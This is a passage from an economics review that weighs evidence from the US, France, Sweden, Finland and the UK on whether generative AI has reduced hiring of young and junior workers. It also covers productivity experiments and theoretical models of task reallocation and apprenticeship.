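Most of the difference remains unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young people may still be getting jobs in exposed occupations, but at employers outside the ADP sample. If so, the ADP figures would be right about ADP's clients but overstate the national loss. Tucker's results make this less likely to be the full explanation, because the unemployment insurance records include those other employers and still show a sizable decline. But the records classify people by industry, so they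 can't show how many young people work in exposed occupations. For now, it seems safest to treat the 19% gap as a figure for ADP's clients and assume the national gap is smaller.

### Why unemployment has not jumped

If fewer young people are getting into exposed occupations, more of them might be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year because new graduates are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with previous summers.

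Researchers find no significant rise in the official unemployment rate for recent graduates, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. That rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including them raises it by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2022, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. The gap in the ADP data was already 15% by July 2025, so the baseline would include some of any damage. A survey of this size could also miss a modest rise.

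The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* uses the same survey to compare people aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree. Mean AI exposure is 1.00 for the graduates' occupations and −0.61 for the other group's, on a scale where the average occupation scores 0. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. It should have risen more for the graduates if AI were behind the weak job market.

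Neither result rules out a fall in hiring in exposed occupations. The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it misses graduates who end up in other occupations. Suppose that out of 100 graduates, 60 work in exposed occupations, 35 work in other occupations and 5 are unemployed. If employers in exposed occupations hire nine fewer graduates, and those nine find work in shops and restaurants, employment in exposed occupations falls by 15% but unemployment stays at 5%. If some of the nine go to graduate school instead, they leave the labor force, and the unemployment rate hardly changes.

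The nine may also take jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had. Unemployment would then rise among non-graduates, even though the original problem was in graduate occupations. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the similar rise in both groups.

Unemployment data by occupation do not solve the problem, as Atkinson and Yamco point out, because the Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their most recent job. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café and is now looking for a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker.

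*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most AI-exposed new graduates, partly because they shifted toward lower-paying sectors. Those sectors include retail and food service, according to Gioino's Fortune article *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (2026).

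A 5-point fall in employment among only the most exposed graduates would have a much smaller effect on unemployment among all graduates. If the most exposed were a quarter of all graduates and the rest were unaffected, overall graduate employment would fall by only 1.25 points, and unemployment would rise by less than that because some of those without a job would not be looking for one. Downgrading, in which graduates take jobs that do not require a degree, also does not seem unusually common by past standards. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years. The share was higher among those who graduated in the aftermath of the Great Recession, and also as late as 2017.

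### Layoffs in California

In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues find suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Unemployment insurance claims have an advantage over payroll data for studying layoffs, because a worker who disappears from a payroll may have quit, whereas people who claim benefits have usually lost their jobs. But claims are almost no use for studying entry-level hiring. People who have never held a job generally cannot claim, so the data miss graduates who fail to find a first one.

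The California result does not necessarily contradict the national data. It concerns college-educated workers rather than young ones in particular, and layoffs could rise in one state without much effect on national figures. California also has unusually many technology firms, many of which cut staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those cuts could account for some of the layoffs in exposed jobs.

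### France

In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues study hiring in more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist with.

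Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and adds that the jobs easiest to automate are often ones people can do from home.

The 28% is a fall in hires, so it is not comparable with the 19% gap in employment. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers and normally hires 20 a year to replace the 20 who leave. A 28% cut would mean 5.6 fewer hires, so employment would be 5.6% lower after a year if 20 people still left. But Bergeaud and colleagues find that contract terminations in France have declined too, so fewer people left. They also find no significant difference in total employment between firms that report intensive use of AI and other firms.

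France had the same combination of less hiring and fewer departures as the US. The French hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, so some young people may have entered the same occupations on fixed-term contracts or apprenticeships instead.

### Sweden and Finland

The closest foreign counterpart to the ADP study is *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026), which studies Sweden. Its data are in some ways better because they come from monthly declarations in which employers report everyone they employ, and so cover the whole employed population. The study ranks occupations by a different index of exposure to generative AI but, like the firm-adjusted ADP estimates, compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with less exposed ones within the same employer and month.

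By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. The decline was 4.9% at ages 26 to 30 and smaller in older groups, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%. Most of the change was recent. The decline for the youngest group averaged only 1% over the period since ChatGPT's release.

Part of the gap between the 5.5% decline in Sweden and the 19% decline in the US is due to method, because the 19% is not adjusted for differences between firms. The latest adjusted ADP estimates put the US decline at 5 to 7 log points in the most exposed fifth and 11 to 13 in the next. The Swedish estimate is at the low end of that range, and the Swedish data stop a year earlier. In Sweden, people in their late twenties have fallen behind almost as much as the youngest workers, but in the US they have fallen behind much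 less.

In the Swedish data, employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was not moving in parallel before ChatGPT in any age group, which weakens the comparison. The earlier differences were about as large as the average change afterward. For workers under 30, though, the earlier trend favored the exposed occupations, so it pointed to growth rather than the decline that followed. Even with the assumed start of the effect moved back to July 2022, the estimates stay flat through 2023 and fall sharply only in 2024 and 2025.

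Swedish employment law is another possible reason why young workers have been affected most. When an employer has too little work, the law's seniority rules generally protect the longest-serving employees, so recent recruits are laid off first. If demand for some kind of office work fell and AI could do the work of a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old equally well, the 25-year-old would still be more likely to lose the job. An age gap can therefore appear even if AI is no better at beginners' tasks than at anyone else's. Comparing workers within the same employer does not remove this effect if the fall in demand is limited to occupations exposed to AI.

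Lodefalk and colleagues also found a somewhat different pattern in 4.6 million job advertisements. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and by about 6% more after ChatGPT, though the further fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues instead of their own index, more of the decline fell in the ChatGPT period, so the result depends on which exposure measure is used.

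The number of young workers can fall without a clear AI effect on job advertisements, because an advertisement does not determine the age of the person hired. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that employers may be posting similar numbers of vacancies but filling fewer of them with juniors. They did not track whether the missing young workers found jobs in other occupations, and they did not observe which employers used AI.

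Finland does not show the same pattern as Sweden. Kauhanen and Rouvinen, in *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, repeated the ADP analysis with the national income register. They found no evidence that AI had displaced young workers and no harm to wage growth from exposure. According to Lodefalk and colleagues, the Finnish result stays the same when the comparison is within employers, so Sweden's use of that method does not explain why the countries differ. Differences in the exposure indices or the timing of the data might. Still, such different results in two neighboring countries with comprehensive registers make it less likely that generative AI inevitably reduces demand for beginners.

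### The United Kingdom

*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compares UK firms by how exposed their work is to large language models. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation is associated with 0.4% fewer junior positions and a negligible change in senior ones. Highly exposed firms also cut their advertisements for technical and creative jobs. The pattern by seniority resembles the American one by age, but the effect is tiny. Even for two firms that differ in exposure by two and a half standard deviations, which is a large difference, the estimate implies a gap of only 1% in junior positions.

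### Where the studies agree and disagree

Official statistics and data from other countries mostly show the same direction as the ADP result, with Finland the clear exception. US administrative records and data from Sweden, France and the UK show weaker employment for young or junior workers in AI-exposed work. US surveys show the same pattern, but less clearly.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the gap merely reflects which employers use ADP. It is much weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose and remote work spread in all of these countries at about the same time as generative AI arrived, and either could have produced similar gaps in all of them. Finding the pattern in a fifth or sixth country would therefore do little to rule them out.

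Young people's employment losses also come mainly from reduced hiring in Tucker's records, the Current Population Survey and the French contracts, all of which separate people who start jobs from people who leave them. The California claims suggest that layoffs may also contribute, particularly among workers who are past their first job.

Estimates of the size vary widely, from zero in Finland to more than 20 points in US professional, information and financial services. Some of this variation arises because the estimates differ in whether they compare industries or occupations, measure hires or employment, and use data ending in 2024 or 2026. But estimates from the ADP data and the American Community Survey differ by a factor of six even when they cover the same country, years and exposure groups.

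## Why would firms hire fewer beginners if AI makes beginners more productive?

Many experiments with generative AI at work have found that it helps the least experienced or least skilled workers most, yet hiring of young people has been weak. Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, asks in *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) how the same technology could be the most helpful tool for novices and also eliminate their jobs. Both can be true because the experiments measure how much a person gets done with AI, while hiring depends on how many people a firm needs for the work it can sell, and on whether that work needs a person at all.

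### The experiments

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents working for a company that sells business software. The agents were given a tool built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, that suggested replies during chats, which they could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet.

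Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the most experienced agents' rate barely changed and the most skilled gave slightly worse service. Agents with two months on the job who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. Agents stayed above their old productivity even when the tool was down, so some of the gain came from learning.

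Coding experiments from the same period gave similar results. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reports that developers using an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and that the less experienced ones gained more. The 26% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Current AI is far more capable than the tools in either study, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest.

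*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms the pattern. In early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of 5,940 customer service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 1.2%, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. But all the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the experiment compares weak and strong newcomers rather than newcomers and veterans.

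In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.14 higher with it. This comparison also doesn't quite match the one that matters for entry-level hiring, because the groups differed in education and everyone was between 25 and 45.

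Some results show larger gains for experienced workers than for beginners. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers and early-career developers benefited little, if at all. A plausible explanation for the mixed results, suggested in *Verified, not generated* (2026), is that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and widens them when users have to decide for themselves which output to trust. A randomized experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) fits this explanation. Participants standing in for early-career workers studied a technical subject with or without a language model, and how much they gained depended on how well they could question the model and check its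 answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge.

AI often helps beginners most on well-defined tasks, but not always. For the rest of the argument, we assume that it does.

### More output per worker can mean fewer workers

Suppose labor is a firm's only input, wages are fixed and competition keeps the price equal to cost. Let $A$ be output per worker and $w$ the wage. One unit of the product then costs $w/A$, so higher productivity lowers the price. Sales are proportional to $(w/A)^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is again the size of the elasticity of product demand. Dividing sales by output per worker gives the number of workers:

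$$L\;\propto\;\frac{(w/A)^{-\eta}}{A}\;\propto\;A^{\eta-1}$$

If AI raises output per worker by 25%, the price falls by 20%. What happens to employment depends on how customers respond:

| Elasticity of product demand ($\eta$) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |

The break-even point is 1 because AI costs nothing in this example and works only by making people more productive.

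The outlook for beginners is worse if AI makes only beginners more productive, because their pay is only part of the firm's costs. Suppose a firm needs junior and senior work in fixed proportions, and juniors account for 20% of its costs. If AI raises juniors' output by 25% and seniors' output doesn't change, the firm's cost per unit falls by only 4%. Even with $\eta=2$, sales grow by just 8.5%, so the firm needs 8.5% more seniors but 13% fewer juniors. Junior employment would hold steady only if $\eta$ were about 5.5. AI can therefore substitute for juniors while complementing seniors, even when it makes only juniors more productive.

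Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Juniors have become cheaper per unit of work, so a firm that can move work from seniors to juniors will do so, and demand for juniors will hold up better. The customer support study cannot show whether demand for juniors rises or falls, because Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on the firm's overall demand for labor. They note that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for AI that replaces workers altogether.

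### The task model

Hosseini and Lichtinger let firms move work between juniors and seniors, and also let AI take over some tasks completely. Their model ranks a firm's tasks from the simplest, $x=0$, to the most complex, $x=1$. One unit of junior labor produces $\gamma_J(x)$ on task $x$, and one unit of senior labor produces $\gamma_S(x)$. Seniors' relative advantage, $\gamma_S(x)/\gamma_J(x)$, grows with complexity. The firm gives each task to whoever does it more cheaply, so juniors do everything below some boundary $\hat{x}$ and seniors do the rest. At the boundary, the two cost the same:

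$$\frac{w_J}{\gamma_J(\hat{x})}=\frac{w_S}{\gamma_S(\hat{x})}$$

AI then takes over every task up to $\alpha$, which lies below $\hat{x}$, so only juniors lose tasks to it directly. On the remaining tasks, it multiplies juniors' productivity by $1+\delta_J$ and seniors' by $1+\delta_S$. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that $\delta_J$ is at least as large as $\delta_S$, in line with the experiments. The boundary moves up to $\hat{x}'$, where

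$$\frac{\gamma_S(\hat{x}')}{\gamma_J(\hat{x}')}=\frac{1+\delta_J}{1+\delta_S}\cdot\frac{\gamma_S(\hat{x})}{\gamma_J(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose that seniors are 1.5 times as productive as juniors at the old boundary, and that AI adds 25% to juniors' productivity and 5% to seniors'. Juniors can then take on tasks at which an unaided senior would be up to about 1.8 times as productive as an unaided junior.

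Write $l_J(x)$ for the junior labor used on task $x$ before AI and $l'_J(x)$ for the amount used afterward. The change in demand for juniors has three parts:

$$\Delta L_J=\underbrace{-\int_0^{\alpha}l_J(x)\,dx}_{\text{displacement}}+\underbrace{\int_{\alpha}^{\hat{x}}\left[l'_J(x)-l_J(x)\right]dx}_{\text{productivity}}+\underbrace{\int_{\hat{x}}^{\hat{x}'}l'_J(x)\,dx}_{\text{reallocation}}$$

- **Displacement** is the junior work that AI now does. It always lowers demand for juniors.
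- **Productivity** is the change in the labor needed for tasks that juniors keep. The new amount is $\rho(1+\delta_J)^{\varepsilon-1}$ times the old one. Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning how easily the firm can make its product with more of one task and less of another. The factor $\rho$ is at most 1, because AI lowers the cost of the whole product and the firm leans less on tasks that have not become cheaper to the same degree. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or less, this effect also lowers demand for juniors.
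- **Reallocation** is the work that juniors take over from seniors. It raises demand for juniors, or leaves it unchanged if AI helps both groups equally.

Suppose a firm employs 100 juniors, and AI takes over tasks that occupied 20 of them. Let $\delta_J=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=0.95$. The remaining tasks used to occupy 80 juniors and now occupy $80\times0.95\times1.25^{-0.5}$, or about 68. To keep all 100, the firm would have to give juniors enough senior work to occupy the other 32.

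In this model, seniors lose no tasks to AI, but they lose some to juniors. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or less, they also need less time for the tasks they keep, so demand for them falls too. Juniors lose more than seniors if AI automates a lot of simple work, if its extra help to juniors is moderate, and if seniors' advantage rises steeply around the boundary, so that few tasks move from seniors to juniors. The second condition matters because extra help moves work toward juniors, which means the experimental results are partly good news for them. The main threat to juniors is displacement, which the experiments could not detect because they compared people doing a job with and without AI and did not test AI doing the job without a person.

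The model holds output fixed, so it can explain why juniors would fall behind seniors but not why demand for seniors would rise. It also assumes that AI automates only tasks juniors do, which gets harder to defend as AI improves. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that juniors would still fall behind if AI automated some senior work too, as long as it automated a larger share of junior work.

One analysis of job postings supports displacement more than reallocation, and so does an experiment within Rost and Stephany's German survey. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Half the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardized and clearly structured. The other half read that it required judgment, context and independent problem-solving. Managers who read about the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner,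 by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight as slightly more important, by 0.15 points.

Rost and Stephany argue that if firms wanted fewer beginners only because each one now produces more, the complexity of the work should not matter. It did matter, so managers appear to be considering which tasks AI can do, although higher productivity could also be reducing hiring. The managers were responding to a hypothetical situation, and their actual hiring might differ.

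### Hiring a beginner as an investment

The argument so far assumes that firms hire beginners only for the work they do now. Many firms also hire them because they will need experienced people later. One might expect this to protect entry-level jobs, since a law firm that can automate contract review will still need partners in fifteen years.

Someone has to pay to train beginners. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is complete. Beginners usually can't pay in cash, and they can't easily borrow because a lender can't repossess what they have learned. Instead, they pay for it by accepting wages below the value of their work. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour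 for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the associate's salary and training.

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how a firm would run such a bargain before AI. The firm first teaches the beginner just enough to produce $1/e$, or about 37%, of what a fully trained worker produces ($e\approx2.718$). The beginner then earns the rest of the knowledge gradually by working.

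A simplified version shows where the $1/e$ comes from. Let a trained worker produce 1 unit a year forever, and let $r$ be the interest rate. The beginner earns nothing during training but can leave at any time and live off what they already know. With $\tau$ years of training left, staying is worth $e^{-r\tau}/r$, while leaving with enough knowledge to produce $x$ a year is worth $x/r$. The most the firm can have taught by then without losing the beginner is therefore $x=e^{-r\tau}$. If training lasts $T$ years, the present value of the beginner's work to the firm is

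$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,e^{-r(T-t)}\,dt=T e^{-rT}$$

This is largest when $T=1/r$, and the beginner then starts at $x=e^{-1}$. Faster training would give the firm less cheap labor, while slower training would mean teaching less at the start and waiting longer for valuable work.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI that can do the simplest work alone. A beginner who knows less than the AI is of no use to the firm, so the firm must first give away enough knowledge to get the beginner past that point. The effect on apprenticeships depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, which is what a fully trained worker produces with AI's help divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above $e$, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below $e$, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make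 apprenticeships collapse.

The table uses the simplified version above, with a 10% interest rate and a trained worker's output fixed at 100 a year. The last column is the value of the beginner's work to the firm before subtracting hiring and teaching costs.

| Output of AI alone | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Value, in years of a trained worker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
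| 50 | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 1.8 |

The value falls slowly at first and then quickly. If hiring and teaching a beginner costs as much as a trained worker produces in two years, then in the second row the firm still trains beginners, but in the third it stops, even though a trained worker is still more productive than AI.

AI also makes trained workers more productive, which gives firms more reason to take on apprentices. If a trained worker's output and AI's output alone both doubled, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the firm would gain twice as much from each apprentice. A ratio below $e$ therefore means the bargain is no longer guaranteed to hold, though it still may. Rayo describes this in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) as a race between the floor and the ceiling of an apprenticeship.

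Firms' need for successors doesn't solve the problem, because each firm would rather hire people another firm has trained. Firms could still train beginners if the beginners could commit to working for lower pay afterward, or if the government covered part of the cost. Universities could also help by training students beyond AI's level before they start work. The model depends heavily on beginners having no other way to pay for their training, and there is little direct evidence yet that firms have cut hiring for this reason.

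### Fewer places with the best mentors

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, starts from the same bargain but focuses on who learns from whom. In the model, each expert runs one project made up of $N$ simple tasks. Machines can do $I$ of them, and the expert hires $N-I$ novices for the rest. Novices pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert and later become exactly as skilled as that expert, so they compete to work with the best ones. Pay can't fall below zero, so the very best experts have more applicants than places.

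Every novice finds a job in the basic model, so the only question is which experts hire them. If $F$ is the distribution of skill among experts and $a$ is the skill of the weakest one who hires, then with equal numbers of novices and experts

$$(N-I)\,[1-F(a)]=1$$

If each project needs four novices, the top 25% of experts hire all of them. If AI takes over enough tasks that a project needs only 2.5, the best experts let some novices go, and the top 40% of experts hire. Output rises immediately, because machines are better at the tasks they take over and more experts can run projects. But more novices learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors, so growth can slow even though the number of entry-level jobs has not changed.

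Ide's model predicts that beginners will move from leading employers to lesser ones. Unlike Garicano and Rayo's model, it does not explain a fall in total entry-level employment. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms. Such moves could help explain why the gap is larger in the ADP records, which cover few very small firms, than in national surveys.

The result depends on experts having a fixed amount of time and attention. If AI also reduced the supervision a project needs, so that the best experts could run two projects with 2.5 novices each, they would take on five novices instead of four, and best practices would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better.

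### The case that AI helps beginners get in

The opposing argument is that AI makes hard jobs easier and so opens them to people who could not have done them before. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this *simplification*. In their model, AI can automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or lower the skill it requires. They use a long-running US survey of people's careers to estimate how skills affect pay and how people learn on the job. They then use language models to rate what AI could do to each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

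In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of high earners' wages (90th percentile) to low earners' wages (10th percentile) falls by 24%, mainly because simplification lets less skilled workers into jobs that used to be closed to them. These results assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

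The results are less encouraging for young graduates than they look, because a 23-year-old with a computer science degree is a beginner but not a low-skilled worker. If AI lets people without degrees do the work of a junior analyst, the graduate has more competition. Althoff and Reichardt find that the occupations with the largest employment gains are often those where relative wages fall most, partly because of this competition. They also find that simplifying tasks slows learning, because people in their model build skills by doing tasks that are hard for them.

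The model also does little to explain a hiring freeze. In it, wages and prices adjust until markets clear, and workers whose tasks AI takes over either spend more time on their remaining tasks or change occupation. That may be reasonable over decades, but it is less useful for explaining the first few years, when firms can stop advertising entry-level jobs.

Much of the disagreement is over whether a beginner with AI can do a senior's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model predicts a larger fall in employment for juniors only if seniors' advantage rises steeply with task complexity, so that beginners can take over little of their work. The optimistic case holds only if AI narrows that advantage on complex tasks and employers trust beginners with them. The experiments support this case where AI's suggestions are reliable, but much senior work consists of noticing when a plausible answer is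 wrong, and AI helps least with this when the user can't already do it.

In a 2026 study of job advertisements cited by Rost and Stephany, Westby and colleagues found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT. For the remaining junior jobs, employers asked for more experience and better problem-solving and communication skills. If AI only made the work simpler, we would expect these requirements to fall, though employers can also be pickier in any weak job market.

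## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers?

Comparisons between occupations cannot show whether the employers hiring fewer beginners are the ones using AI, because firms that use AI and firms that don't employ people in the same exposed occupations. Suppose one accounting firm has automated its bookkeeping with AI and another does not use AI. If AI reduces demand for beginners, hiring of beginners should fall more at the first firm. A slump in demand for accountants would affect both firms, so comparing them would cancel out its effect.

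But firms choose whether to adopt AI. Those that do are often larger or more technical, and might have changed their hiring anyway. As with occupations, comparing adopters with non-adopters also overstates the loss of jobs if non-adopters hire the juniors that adopters turn away. The comparison understates any effect if employees at firms counted as non-adopters use ChatGPT on their own, because it is then between firms that use more AI and firms that use less.

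### How to find adopters in job advertisements

Hosseini and Lichtinger use LinkedIn résumés from about 66 million US workers, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and 199 million job advertisements. The May 2026 version of their study covers 281,111 firms from 2015 to March 2025.

Revelio's algorithm sorts positions into seven seniority levels based on the job and the worker's history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the bottom two levels junior and the other five senior. Their junior group differs from the 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP study. On average, these workers had started their first listed job roughly ten years earlier, and many were assistants or technicians, jobs that people hold at any age.

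A firm counts as an adopter if it advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. A keyword search found 603,152 advertisements that mentioned terms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and a language model picked out 131,845 that were for integrators. This gave 10,433 adopters, which are only 3.7% of the firms but have 16% of the employment. They differ a lot from the others:

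| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |

Workers' own job descriptions suggest that the classification reflects real use of AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions that mention AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

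### Employment after 2022

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI started falling relative to non-adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at non-adopters, on the same trend as since 2015.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimate a triple difference. Let $\Delta J$ and $\Delta S$ be the percentage changes in junior and senior employment, with $A$ for adopters and $N$ for non-adopters. The estimate is roughly

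$$(\Delta J_A-\Delta S_A)-(\Delta J_N-\Delta S_N)$$

Suppose junior employment falls by 7% at adopters and grows by 2% at non-adopters, while senior employment grows by 4% at both. The triple difference is (−7 − 4) − (2 − 4) = −9. The full version removes shocks that hit a firm's juniors and seniors equally, as well as shocks to all juniors in a broad industry. The estimate is again a decline of about 9% after six quarters, though a hiring freeze at adopters could still produce this result.

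However, the decline had already begun by the end of March 2023, when fewer than a fifth of the 10,433 firms could have adopted AI. Only about 30 firms a month first advertised for an integrator before 2023, and no more than 456 a month did in 2023. Both estimates count a firm as an adopter throughout, even before it first advertised. Firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have affected this type of firm.

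Hosseini and Lichtinger line firms up by the date of their first job advertisement for an AI integrator. Junior employment does not diverge significantly in the eight quarters before that date. It starts falling about two quarters after it and is 8% lower after eight quarters. A shock that hit all firms at the same time would not easily produce this pattern. But the data end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter estimate can only come from firms that had adopted by March 2023.

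In the same analysis for senior workers, employment at adopters rose by about 10% relative to other firms in the two years before adoption, then roughly leveled off. Hosseini and Lichtinger emphasize that it did not fall. But the pattern also fits firms that were expanding quickly until around the time they adopted AI and then slowed down, and a slowdown would hurt juniors most.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

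After the start of 2023, adopters hired about four fewer junior workers per quarter, relative to non-adopters. They also lost about one fewer junior worker per quarter, which offset some of the drop in hiring. Promotions out of junior positions rose slightly but made little difference.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in junior hiring at adopters as about 80%, because they compare a drop of four hires per quarter with an average of 5.06. That seems to be the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters make about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer junior hires is a fall of about 27%.

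The smaller figure also fits the employment estimates. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure leave a firm with about three fewer juniors each quarter, or 17 or 18 fewer after six quarters. The average adopter has about 226 juniors, so this is a decline of about 8%.

Junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI in every sector examined, including manufacturing and health care, so the result is less likely to come entirely from technology companies cutting back after their pandemic hiring boom. Employment declined most for juniors from mid-ranking universities and least for those from the most and least prestigious ones. AI exposure does not explain that pattern, since juniors from more prestigious universities work in more exposed jobs.

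### Do exposed jobs and tasks disappear?

If AI is replacing junior workers, their employment should fall most in the jobs where AI can do the most work. Between late 2022 and early 2025, at firms that adopted AI, junior employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones, after subtracting the same comparison at firms that did not adopt it. The equivalent measure for senior workers continued to rise.

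The junior measure had risen by about 14 log points between early 2018 and late 2022, so the later fall reversed only half of that growth. Firms that had hired too many junior developers before 2022 and then corrected would show much the same pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue against this explanation because total junior employment did not rise faster at adopters before 2023. In exposed occupations, however, junior employment did rise faster at adopters.

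Advertisements allow a more direct test, because they list what employers want people to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger took 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms and had a language model match each one to tasks in the O\*NET database. Let $p_0$ be the share of a firm's junior advertisements in an occupation that included a task before 2023, and $p_1$ the share afterward. They measure the task's growth as

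$$200\times\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1+p_0}$$

If a task falls from 30% of advertisements to 20%, its growth is −40. Growth is −200 for a task that disappears and +200 for a new one.

At firms that adopted AI, a task one standard deviation more exposed to AI than another grew about 4 points less in junior job advertisements, after subtracting the same difference at firms that did not adopt AI. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 points. Exposed tasks did not decline significantly in senior advertisements.

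This is some of the best evidence that AI is displacing junior work in particular, but it is statistically weak. The estimate for juniors has a standard error of more than 2 points, so it is only marginally significant. The difference between juniors and seniors has a p-value of 0.049 in one specification and 0.072 in a stricter one.

In the task model, AI can also help juniors by letting them take over senior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that tasks once typical of senior jobs were moving into junior job advertisements, but their estimates have standard errors of about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a shift as large as the 4-point decline in exposed tasks.

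### Weaknesses of the design

Many firms use AI without advertising for anyone to install it. Counting them as non-adopters would usually make the estimated effect too small. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tried counting firms as adopters if at least one worker's LinkedIn description mentions integrating generative AI. This raised the number of adopters to 38,441, and the estimated decline stayed close to 9%. But only about 42% of recent positions have a description, so even this broader definition probably misses a lot of AI use.

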